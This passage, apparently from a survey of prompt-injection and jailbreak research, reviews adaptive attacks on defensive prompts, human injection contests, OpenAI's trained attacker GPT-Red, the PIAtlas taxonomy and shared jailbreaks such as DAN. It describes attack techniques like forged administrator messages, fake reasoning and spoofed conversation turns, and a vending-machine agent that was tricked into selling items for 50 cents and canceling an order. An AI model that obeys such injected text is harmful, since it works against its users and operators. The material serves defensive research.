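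Their own figures for GPT-5 Mini support a weaker conclusion. The standard attack never worked on that model, even without a defense, so it could not show whether a defensive prompt helped. But the search program's success rate fell from 75% with no defense to 47% with Spotlighting, a difference that is probably too large to be chance in 80 cases. Sandwiching made little difference, at 69%. The team expects a larger budget to break most of the remaining cases, which is plausible because the program ran only once per case and its results varied considerably between runs. Even so, Spotlighting seems to have made attacks harder on this more resistant model, though it achieved almost nothing on one that was easier to attack.

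### The human contest

The contest had 40 challenges based on the same benchmark. For each defense, the organizers chose one scenario and offered it both with and without the defense, on several models. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organizers didn't tell them which challenges had a defense. The contestants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

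These totals don't represent hundreds of separate weaknesses, because contestants had good reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200.

The same incentive distorts the success rates per submission. The rate was higher with Spotlighting on four of the six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 28.8% to 43.7%, but on Grok 4 it fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. Spotlighting probably did not make those four models easier to attack. Contestants may have reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version of the challenge, or spent more submissions on shortening them.

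The team also compared people with the search program on the 29 scenarios that both had attacked. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. People also needed fewer queries overall. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the program. Only three contestants attempted all 29, and the best of them succeeded in 75%. The other two did worse than the program. In late 2025, then, the program was about as good as a committed contestant, and the crowd's advantage came from having many people try.

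### Whether real attackers have such budgets and feedback

One objection to these results is that few real attackers have this much computing power or know this much about the target. The search program received the agent's outputs and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence score. The trained attacker received the section of each research paper that explained the defense. Someone who hides an instruction in an email to a stranger usually learns nothing unless the attack works.

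Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether the defenses work, not how many resources it takes to break them. They let the attacker know the defense and also give it plenty of computing power, as is standard in security research, so that a test measures the strength of the defense and not the limits of one attacker. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography, but they do not count one that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day.

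Their data weaken the objection about budgets. A typical success against Gemini 2.5 Pro took 14 queries, which a person could make in an afternoon, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The objection is stronger for GPT-5 Mini, where attacks still failed after all 800 queries in half of the cases protected by Spotlighting.

The objection that real attackers get less feedback is harder to dismiss, but the experiment on MELON gives some idea of how much secrecy helps a defense. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the search program succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing how MELON worked. Given the details, it produced injections that gave different instructions depending on which of MELON's two runs they were in, and it succeeded in 95%, so secrecy had protected about a fifth of the cases. An attacker can also get most of the missing feedback by practicing on a copy of a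 public product before attacking the real target. This is harder when the target is a company's private agent, with an unknown prompt and unusual tools.

The results are therefore a good reason not to rely on any of these defenses where one success would be disastrous.

### Training an attacker and its targets together

The training defenses had all used attacks that their developers generated with simple rules or weak search methods. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on precomputed attacks also failed. Training gave the classifiers real resistance only when researchers computed new attacks against the current model at every step, and then only to the kinds of attack they had used.

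OpenAI has since applied this idea to language models on a very large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model that the company trained against a group of defending models. The team included Milad Nasr and Sam Toyer, the lead authors of *The Attacker Moves Second* and the Tensor Trust paper. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The software selected a task, a set of files and one of the defenders.
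2. It chose a place where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as a web page, an email or a file, and gave the attacker a goal, such as sending simulated private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker wrote an injection, tried it on the defender, read what the defender did and revised the text. It could repeat this many times before submitting a final version.
4. Programs and language models checked that the attack followed the rules. An invalid attack earned nothing.
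5. The software inserted the final version and let the defender continue its task from that point.
6. The attacker earned a reward if the defender carried out the malicious goal. The defender earned a reward for resisting and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusted both models.

Rewarding the defender for the user's task served the same purpose as Tensor Trust's rule that a defense must accept the correct code.

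The practice attempts in the third step make the attacker adaptive. In a separate test with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues compared sequential attempts, in which the attacker saw the earlier results, with the same number of independent attempts. The sequential attempts succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. In one task, a trained attacker used this feedback to recover a secret PIN by dividing the possible values into groups and working out which group contained the PIN.

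The team also ran smaller experiments to study how the attacker and defender changed during training. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it found a strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions appeared early in training, and more complex attacks appeared only later. When the researchers matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training, later attackers almost always did better against every version of the defender, so they had not forgotten how to beat old defenders while learning to beat new ones. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more resistant than those trained against a fixed one.

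### Too few strategies

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Reinforcement learning encourages this because an attacker that has found a reliable strategy gets more reward by repeating it than by exploring. This also hurts the defender, which gets little practice against other strategies.

Wallace and colleagues added more defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, so that no single strategy worked against all of them. The attacker then did better if it first probed each opponent for a specific weakness. In one experiment with nine fixed defenders, they took the attacks that had beaten each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to their targets.

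Tensor Trust's organizers had met the same problem with their richest players, and they too got more variety by changing the targets.

OpenAI built the full version from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models. The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps internal, could break nearly every model it attacked, up to and including GPT-5.5.

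### How much the training helped GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier on the hardest test of direct prompt injection, and it failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, an attacker making a thousand independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

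The largest improvement was against fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks in OpenAI's test, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Ye and colleagues independently studied the same weakness. OpenAI also checked that the new model had not become less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks should do well against GPT-Red, so tests on unfamiliar material are more informative. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back some datasets and every task in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in the best one. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but the gap between these results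 and 0.05% is large. The training clearly carried over to new tasks and harder attacks, though far from completely.

The team also replayed the human attacks from the IPI Arena against GPT-5.6. All of them failed, though the automatic judge wrongly marked one as a success. The attacks were already dated, since they had targeted models from late 2025.

The newer benchmark that Anthropic uses gives a less favorable result. In the figures that Schneier on Security quoted, GPT-5.6 Sol was barely harder to attack than GPT-5.5, despite a training run of unprecedented size.

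The two companies roughly agree on how vulnerable GPT-5.6 is. OpenAI reports that fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded in a copy of the IPI Arena, and Anthropic's figure for Sol was 3.1% per attempt. They disagree on the trend, since OpenAI found that each new model did better than the last. One possible reason is that OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, so by GPT-5.5 this method may already have produced most of the resistance it could to the attacks in Anthropic's benchmark. Another is that the benchmark contains attacks of a kind that GPT-Red seldom produces. In either case, resistance to a very strong attacker did not bring equal progress against attacks from another source.

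### Results by number of attempts

Anthropic also tests its models with adaptive attackers and reports how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. VentureBeat described the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking turned on, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

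These last two percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use test of Claude Opus 5. If the earlier test also had 14, the safeguards stopped the attacks in three scenarios, and the attacks failed in three others even without safeguards. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, ten attempts would already have broken 86% of the scenarios, so this model's weaknesses were also concentrated in certain tasks.

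In 200 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in only one of the 14 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that they succeeded in none of 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. This result is strong, but it doesn't rule out rare vulnerabilities. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time.

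The coding results seem to show the opposite trend. Attacks never succeeded against Opus 4.6 but broke 13 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5. Anthropic had probably made the test harder, since its automated attacker for coding had refined its methods on earlier models. Opus 5 is unlikely to have been weaker, given how much better it did at computer use. A developer that keeps improving its attacker tests each new model more realistically, but can no longer compare it directly with the old ones. Running the new attacker on the old model as well would restore the comparison.

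Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test of prompt injection, but also that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Resistance to instructions hidden in third-party text and willingness to refuse the user are separate properties, and a developer can improve one while the other gets worse.

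Other companies test differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses how severe jailbreaks are and how well the model's safeguards resist them, and it evaluates cybersecurity separately from chemical and biological harm. Severity matters in these areas because a jailbreak that yields one vague answer is much less useful to an attacker than one that yields full instructions. But a severity assessment cannot be converted into a success rate after 15 or 200 attempts.

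The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort when people and programs are both attacking, because a program can make 800 queries unattended, while a person may spend an evening on 50. Hours of expert work are more relevant to a defender who worries about skilled people. In Anthropic's bounties on its filters, the average time per universal jailbreak rose from 27 hours against one version to 100 hours against the next. The second figure comes from a single jailbreak, which is too little to establish a trend. The average would also fall if attackers used better tools, even if the filter stayed the same.

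### What people still contribute

By mid-2026, the evidence on whether people or programs attack better had shifted toward programs. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the IPI Arena, which differed from those GPT-Red was trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

The 13% figure for GPT-5.1 almost certainly understates what the human contestants achieved together, because in the original contest they broke 35% of the available scenarios even on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average attack success rate, which suggests that the 13% is for individual human attacks. GPT-Red, by contrast, could practice on GPT-5.1 before submitting anything.

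GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human average when it had to write a single attack without practice. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the target. The average human attack is therefore no longer a demanding standard, partly because most contestants are not experts. A fairer comparison would give the best contestants and GPT-Red the same model, feedback and amount of time.

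GPT-Red also succeeded outside a simulation. OpenAI's office had a vending machine run by an AI agent, which set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers on Slack. After practicing on a simulated copy, GPT-Red sent the real agent messages with forged details that made them seem to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents too, and canceled another customer's order.

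In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They progressed at a similar pace on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks that worked. Specialized training seems to matter most against targets that a general model cannot break.

In all of these tests, someone had already decided what to attack. GPT-Red normally received a goal and a place to put its text, and mainly had to find words that worked. A real attacker also has to find the opportunity, such as an agent that reads calendar invitations or has access to a payment system worth exploiting. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. They also trained it less on jailbreaks, images and long conversations, so its advantage may be smaller in those areas.

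Companies still pay people to attack their models. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red, and Anthropic runs a bug bounty in addition to its automated tests. People are probably no longer needed to produce thousands of variations on a known attack. They are more useful for choosing targets that the automated tests omit and checking whether an apparent success is real. Even in the vending machine test, OpenAI's researchers chose the machine, described how it worked and set all three goals.

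## Whether new attacks are new in kind

People and programs keep finding attacks that work on models trained to resist earlier ones, but many of these attacks only reword old techniques. Defenders need to know how many use new techniques, because a model that has learned to resist a technique should also resist most rewordings of it but may not resist an attack that works differently.

### Five ways an attack can be new

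Suppose the developer of the email assistant has trained it to ignore the seed catalogue's request for a place at the top of the list. The sender could respond with any of these changes:

- New wording: the catalogue asks the assistant to mention it first.
- A new combination of known techniques: the catalogue describes its request as a routine last step in sorting mail and adds that the mail administrator has approved it. Attackers had used both ideas before, but separately.
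- A new technique: the catalogue claims that most other assistants already list it first, when earlier attacks had cited only authority or urgency. Popularity is a new reason to comply, but the attack still works by giving a reason.
- A new technique class: earlier attacks had all given reasons, and the catalogue instead makes its last line look like a message from the user.
- A new channel of delivery: the original line arrives in a calendar invitation.

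People who sort attacks more finely will find more new ones, so any claim about novelty needs a stated scheme.

### Six classes in PIAtlas

In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis of the University of Southern California published PIAtlas, which classifies prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text. Their paper, *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), starts with a fixed request, such as emailing meeting notes to an outside address, and examines which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make the model comply.

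To determine whether new attacks are new in kind, the researchers describe the model as making six decisions. It reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against its existing instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in context, and chooses the form of its reply. Each decision depends on a different part of the injected text, and each part defines a class of attack. This account simplifies how models behave and does not describe how they compute. The researchers based it on how companies train and prompt models, how models imitate human writing, and which attacks were already on record.

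Each class contains several techniques, 34 in all, which are divided into 131 sub-techniques that can be recognized in real text. For example, claiming to be an administrator is a sub-technique of authority claim, a social engineering technique. If the attacker instead formats the text to look like a system message, the attack belongs to structural spoofing, because it changes the text's apparent source, not the reason given for complying.

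The last two columns of the table give the share of attack templates that use each class. A template is an attack with its specific request removed, and it can use several classes. The curated templates come from 13 benchmarks, and the others are a sample of 4,000 from the main phase of LLMail-Inject, where contestants faced working defenses.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Curated | LLMail-Inject |
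|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, such as its rank or emphasis | 7 | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 5 | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | 8 | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role in which the model acts | 4 | 14% | 4% |
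| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 3 | 8% | 12% |

Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels and quoted the words that justified each one. One researcher also labeled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels agreed closely on classes, though the model identified obfuscation and social engineering somewhat too often.

### Coarse and fine counts

The 4,663 curated templates contain 41 combinations of classes and 631 combinations of techniques. Six classes allow only 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, so about two thirds have already appeared. The 34 techniques allow 6,579 combinations of up to three, which is the median number of techniques in a curated template. Next year's attacks will therefore include little that is new when counted by class, though new combinations of techniques may appear every week.

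Counts based on techniques are also less reliable than counts based on classes. The model and the human labeler chose exactly the same classes for 87% of the 300 templates, but exactly the same techniques for only 56%. Some of the 631 combinations probably result from labeling errors.

Toyer and colleagues counted the sentient door, an attack used in Tensor Trust, as a strategy of its own, while Damianakis and Psounis break it down into a persona and an instruction that waits for a trigger. They also treat the widely transferable holodeck template as a simulation combined with text disguised as structured data. Both attacks spread widely, and both can be described as combinations of familiar parts.

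Software that compares texts by meaning is unreliable for detecting this kind of novelty. Damianakis and Psounis used such software to group the curated templates, instructing it to focus on rhetorical strategy and ignore topic. Each benchmark's writing style hid the similarities, so two templates that used identical techniques but came from different benchmarks landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs.

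Other classification schemes would give different counts. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) distinguish nine dimensions along which injections differ, and find that most of nine benchmarks cover only a small part of the possibilities. They point out that the same instruction can be an attack in one context and a legitimate request in another, depending on what the user wants and what the system's policies allow. An old text in a new setting could therefore count as a new attack.

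### Whether any class appeared after 2023

None of the six classes first appeared after 2023. The 20 templates that Greshake and colleagues published that year include all six, and each class appears in at least six of them. Five templates from an earlier project, PromptInject (2022), contain only instruction manipulation and output coercion.

Damianakis and Psounis also examined 44 classification schemes published between 2022 and September 2026, with 1,488 categories in total. They could place 779 categories in at least one of their classes. The other 709 describe something else, such as the attacker's goal, and none required a seventh class. Several attacks that people had proposed as new also fit:

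- Long series of invented exchanges, and forged reasoning, are fabricated dialogue, which belongs to structural spoofing.
- Conversations that escalate gradually exploit the model's earlier agreement, which belongs to social engineering.
- Strings of nonsense found by an optimization program usually count as obfuscation.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every injection contains an instruction, so a text that fits no other class counts as instruction manipulation. An attack that worked by an unknown mechanism could be put in that class without anyone noticing. The researchers also knew the older attacks when they designed the classes, and they assigned the categories to those classes themselves.

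Their rules also make a seventh class slow to appear. A new class must use a mechanism that no existing class covers, and it must not fit as a technique within one. It must also recur in at least three independent public sources and require a different kind of defense. An entirely new attack from November 2026 would not qualify yet. PIAtlas excludes images or sounds altered to influence a model without containing readable instructions. Damianakis and Psounis therefore call the six classes a working approximation that a new attack could refute.

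Even if the list is complete, an old class of attack can remain dangerous for years. Forged reasoning belongs to a class that attackers were already using in 2023, yet most of these forgeries still worked on GPT-5.1. Once models began writing out their reasoning, attackers could imitate that too, and resistance to older kinds of imitation evidently did not carry over.

### What attackers combine when they face a defense

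Most injections combine techniques from a few classes. Among the curated templates, 38% use a single class and 77% use one or two. In the LLMail-Inject sample, 4% use a single class and about 77% use three or more. Attackers who could see whether a filter had caught them apparently added disguises, false sources and excuses to the basic instruction.

But the comparison depends heavily on one benchmark, Agent Security Bench, which supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates. These combine five standard wrappers with 400 tool names, and none uses social engineering. Without them, the share of curated templates that use social engineering rises from 29% to about 52%, which removes more than half of the gap with LLMail-Inject. The other two large gaps remain. Obfuscation rises only to about 9%, and structural spoofing falls to about 32%.

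The remaining differences may partly reflect the contest. Every contestant attacked an email assistant and wanted it to send a message. The sample also overrepresents emails that made the assistant call its mail tool, because of how the organizers released the data. Most submissions failed, so the shares reflect what people tried more than what worked. Still, the heavy use of structural spoofing fits the leading teams' reports about imitating the markers between turns.

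Defenders have paid little attention to structural spoofing. Only eight of the 29 earlier classification schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compared in detail have a category for it. Scenario framing is similarly neglected in testing. Four agent benchmarks that developers commonly use to evaluate defenses cover two to four classes each, and none contains a template with scenario framing. A defense could therefore do well on all four without being tested against anything like the holodeck template.

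### Old attacks in new channels

PIAtlas leaves out how an injection reaches the model. By its definitions, tool descriptions, an agent's memory and messages between agents are new channels for familiar kinds of text. Damianakis and Psounis analyzed 13 attacks on real products that researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. None took more than three of PIAtlas's classes to describe, and all included instruction manipulation. In many cases the clever part was getting the text to the model or hiding it from people, for example behind a spoiler tag in an online forum.

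A defense that works on one channel can still fail on a new one. *pikit* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing indirect injection, describes earlier tests that sent 13 attacks to coding agents through 16 channels. Most of the successes came from a few pairings of attack and channel, so the risk depended on both the text and the channel.

Training can create such gaps. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training early versions of the model to recognize injections in tool results had made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that the user pasted into the conversation. The attack was old, but the model had learned to resist it only in tool results.

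### Rebuilding later attacks from earlier parts

We can also test for novelty without a fixed list of classes, by breaking known attacks into parts and checking how well those parts account for an unseen attack. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026) does this for jailbreaks by building a dictionary of skills. According to Damianakis and Psounis, its results show that covering more skills in training improves resistance to unseen jailbreaks even when the amount of data stays the same.

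That result would be surprising if later jailbreaks had nothing in common with earlier ones. But the evidence is indirect, since broader training might also make a model warier of odd requests in general. The evidence also concerns jailbreaks, which a model can refuse, whereas an agent that encounters a prompt injection has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the material around it.

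He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, applied a similar method to indirect injection in November 2026. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how each strategy in it diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. Software turns each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. An algorithm finds a much smaller set of such lists, the dictionary **D**, from which it can approximately rebuild every explanation by adding up a few weighted entries.
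4. For the explanation **x** of an unseen injection, the software finds the weights **γ** that minimize ½‖**x** − **Dγ**‖² + λ‖**γ**‖₁. The first term measures how much of the explanation is left over, and the second penalizes the use of many entries.
5. A language model reads descriptions of the entries with the largest weights and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the injection. The software converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1.

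He and colleagues built dictionaries from successful attacks by RL-Hammer and PISmith, two automated attackers trained by reinforcement learning. They then scored a separate set of injections called ChatInject, which imitates the formatting of conversations. As RL-Hammer found more attacks, its score leveled off near 0.20 for attacks on Qwen3-4B and near 0.35 for attacks on Llama-8B, both small open models. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two of nine measurements.

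The team's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earned an extra reward for successful attacks that its current dictionary explained poorly. The dictionary kept its older entries, so the attacker could not earn it again by reusing an earlier strategy. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

The same ChatInject attacks therefore looked mostly new compared with one collection and largely familiar compared with another. A developer whose own tests use only a few strategies will often be surprised, even by attacks that others have seen before. However, the scores cover only one family of unseen attacks and depend on a language model's judgment of what counts as an explanation.

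### When more attacks gave a weaker defense

He and colleagues also tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes better training material. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, and PISmith found more successful attacks on both models. They then trained each model on each collection in two ways, by having it imitate recordings of correct behavior and by reinforcement learning.

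Finally, they attacked the trained models on 40 pairings from another benchmark, using ChatInject and two adaptive search programs. The table shows the highest of the three attack success rates, counted per pairing.

| Model and training | Attacks collected, RL-Hammer / PISmith | ASR after training on RL-Hammer | ASR after training on PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 4,282 / 7,132 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
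| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 / 7,132 | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 1,671 / 1,783 | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 1,671 / 1,783 | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four setups. But with 40 pairings, each pairing accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The large difference in the first row comes from eight pairings, and the other three differences come from only one or two each. If the two defenses were equally strong, a gap as large as the one in the first row would still arise about 6% of the time. The two Llama-8B rows are also weak evidence about the effect of quantity, because the collections were nearly the same size.

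The results show that thousands of extra attacks don't necessarily help. He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's extra successes repeated a few strategies on more tasks, which fits its flat score on unseen attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a related result from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). In that study, adding machine-made attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

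Models trained with the full PIPETTE method did better. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 0% to 10% of AgentDojo tasks for the three models tested, which stayed nearly as useful as before. But PIPETTE also trains the defender with feedback on individual tokens, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of more varied attacks.

### AutoPI and technique coverage

The usual success rate measures how often attacks succeed, but not how many different techniques work. AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis published in November 2026, also measures technique coverage, the share of PIAtlas techniques that appear in at least one successful attack. For each scenario, AutoPI has a language model write one injection for every sub-technique. When an injection fails, AutoPI calls the model again to diagnose the problem, then tries different versions of the same sub-technique.

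The researchers compared it with other automated attackers on AgentDojo. The targets were Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic. The table gives the share of scenarios with at least one success on Qwen, with roughly equal compute, and the number of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded on Haiku. The coverage figures for Qwen come from longer runs of the other attackers.

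| Attacker | Qwen scenarios broken | Techniques covered on Qwen, of 34 | Haiku scenarios broken, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed template | 10.4% | 5 | 4 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 5 |
| AutoPI, all sub-techniques | 42.9% | 31 | 6 |
| AutoPI, refining the fixed template | 68.2% | 20 | 6 |

Climbing the Hill, which trains its attacker in advance, broke about twice as many Qwen scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep, but its successful attacks were less varied. More than 99% of them included an authority claim. Training a model on those attacks would expose it to many false claims of authority but very little fiction or foreign-language text.

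AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it writes its attacks from PIAtlas, the same list used to score coverage. The researchers therefore had a model label every successful text without telling it which program had produced the text, and they also compared the texts using a measure of variety that ignores PIAtlas. AutoPI led on scenarios that the fixed template had not already broken, but PIMiner matched or exceeded it over all scenarios.

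No attacker broke more than 6.2% of the scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5, and the two AutoPI strategies together broke 7.2%. The fixed template alone had broken four scenarios, and the full sweep added only two more, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. The six successes in that sweep covered five of the six classes, so Haiku's few remaining weaknesses were not all of one kind.

The 6.2% does not show how Haiku would fare against the strongest attackers, because small or mid-sized open models wrote the attacks. With only 97 scenarios, the best attacker's underlying rate could also plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports tests of a much stronger attacker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, against several models, including Argon itself. Argon was also the most resistant target, withstanding 87% of the attacks when the attacker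 could make 150 queries but only 66% at the largest budget.

### Training on classes and writing fixed prompts

If the six classes are close to complete, a developer can test each one and make sure training includes them all. Damianakis and Psounis consider the lists of techniques for structural spoofing, scenario framing and output coercion closed at their level of detail. There are only so many ways to mark a speaker, define a situation or constrain a reply. The lists for instruction manipulation and social engineering remain open, since attackers can always think of another reason for the model to comply.

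Training a model on a class of attack does not always make it resistant to that class. Damianakis and Psounis quote results from Google in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. It withstood an attacker restricted to fake conversation turns, a form of structural spoofing, in only 36%. The general attacker could also have used that technique, but evidently had not explored it thoroughly. A developer who relied on the general test would have overestimated the model's resistance.

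Nobody has yet trained a defender on AutoPI's attacks to see whether wider coverage helps. AutoPI used only one sub-technique per injection in these experiments, so it did not search the thousands of possible combinations. In an early test against models including GPT-6 Sol, another attacker guided by PIAtlas succeeded at least once on a high share of tasks, so attacks from known classes still work on recent models.

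Combinations of techniques are a greater problem for a fixed prompt. A prompt can warn against specific techniques, but Jain and colleagues found with the paragraph they added that such warnings help mainly against the techniques they name. An attacker can then look for a combination that no warning describes.

A developer can instead write a general rule, such as telling the model to take goals only from the user. The rule doesn't list techniques, so it also covers new combinations of them. But the model still has to recognize which text the rule applies to. The prompt stays the same, while an attacker who can keep trying has many ways to make a malicious task look necessary for the user's task, as the attacks on Spotlighting did.

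Prompt-level defenses can still help against attacks that don't change. *pikit* reports that such defenses significantly reduced the success of the nine most dangerous combinations of attack, channel and placement on a coding agent.

Defenders can't assume that attackers are unfamiliar with known techniques. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a ready-made database of strategies helped weaker attacking models more than stronger ones. The stronger models probably knew most of the strategies already, or could work them out during the attack.

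## Attacks and defenses in deployed systems

Organizers of contests and experiments know how often people attacked and which defense they faced. Outsiders rarely know these things about a product in daily use. However, people who attack such a product choose their own goals, and its maker can change the model at any time. Much of the early public record of these attacks consists of jailbreaks that ChatGPT users posted for one another.

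### Jailbreaks shared online in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers, and prompt-sharing websites. People had shared the prompts between December 2022 and December 2023 and had labeled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The best known, DAN, told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules.

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, and the busiest shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving on to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models came out.

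The researchers sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 groups, which they call communities. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups averaged 42 days from the first posting to the last, compared with 208 days for the larger groups. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt a jailbreak for longer if it works. This is plausible, but a group of 40 postings will usually span more time than a group of two even if the prompts in both work equally well. The dates also show only when people posted a prompt, not how long others used it.

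Jailbreaks grew longer over the year. They averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Their length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Users may have added text to get past new safeguards, but longer jailbreaks were not clearly more successful.

To test the updates, the team replayed 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest groups against three versions of GPT-3.5. The rates below are the share of responses that answered a forbidden question. They are high even without a jailbreak because many questions were about topics such as legal advice, which the model often answered anyway.

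| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

OpenAI had apparently targeted the jailbreaks, since the November version was no stricter about the questions themselves. The model even refused to add one and one when the request came with a known jailbreak. This defense depended heavily on the jailbreak's wording. When the researchers put typing errors into 10% of the words, the best jailbreak's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to restore a jailbreak's earlier success rate.

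People stopped posting close variants of the original DAN in October 2023, a month before the November version came out. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's patches caused this, but jailbreaks from the large groups still worked well on the June version. OpenAI may have changed the ChatGPT website in ways that these versions don't reflect, or users may simply have preferred newer jailbreaks. As in Tensor Trust, a decline in an attack's popularity doesn't prove that a defense stopped it.

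### Public lists and private channels

A public list of jailbreaks also helps defenders. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), visitors to the website JailbreakChat voted prompts up or down, so anyone at OpenAI could see which ones users considered most effective. Some Discord users avoided this exposure by asking others not to repost their jailbreaks. One group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

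Discord was still an important source of jailbreaks in 2025, when *PrompTrend* found that 42.9% of those it tracked across several platforms had appeared there first. Jailbreaks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. These rates are far below those of 2023, but the two studies used different models and prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

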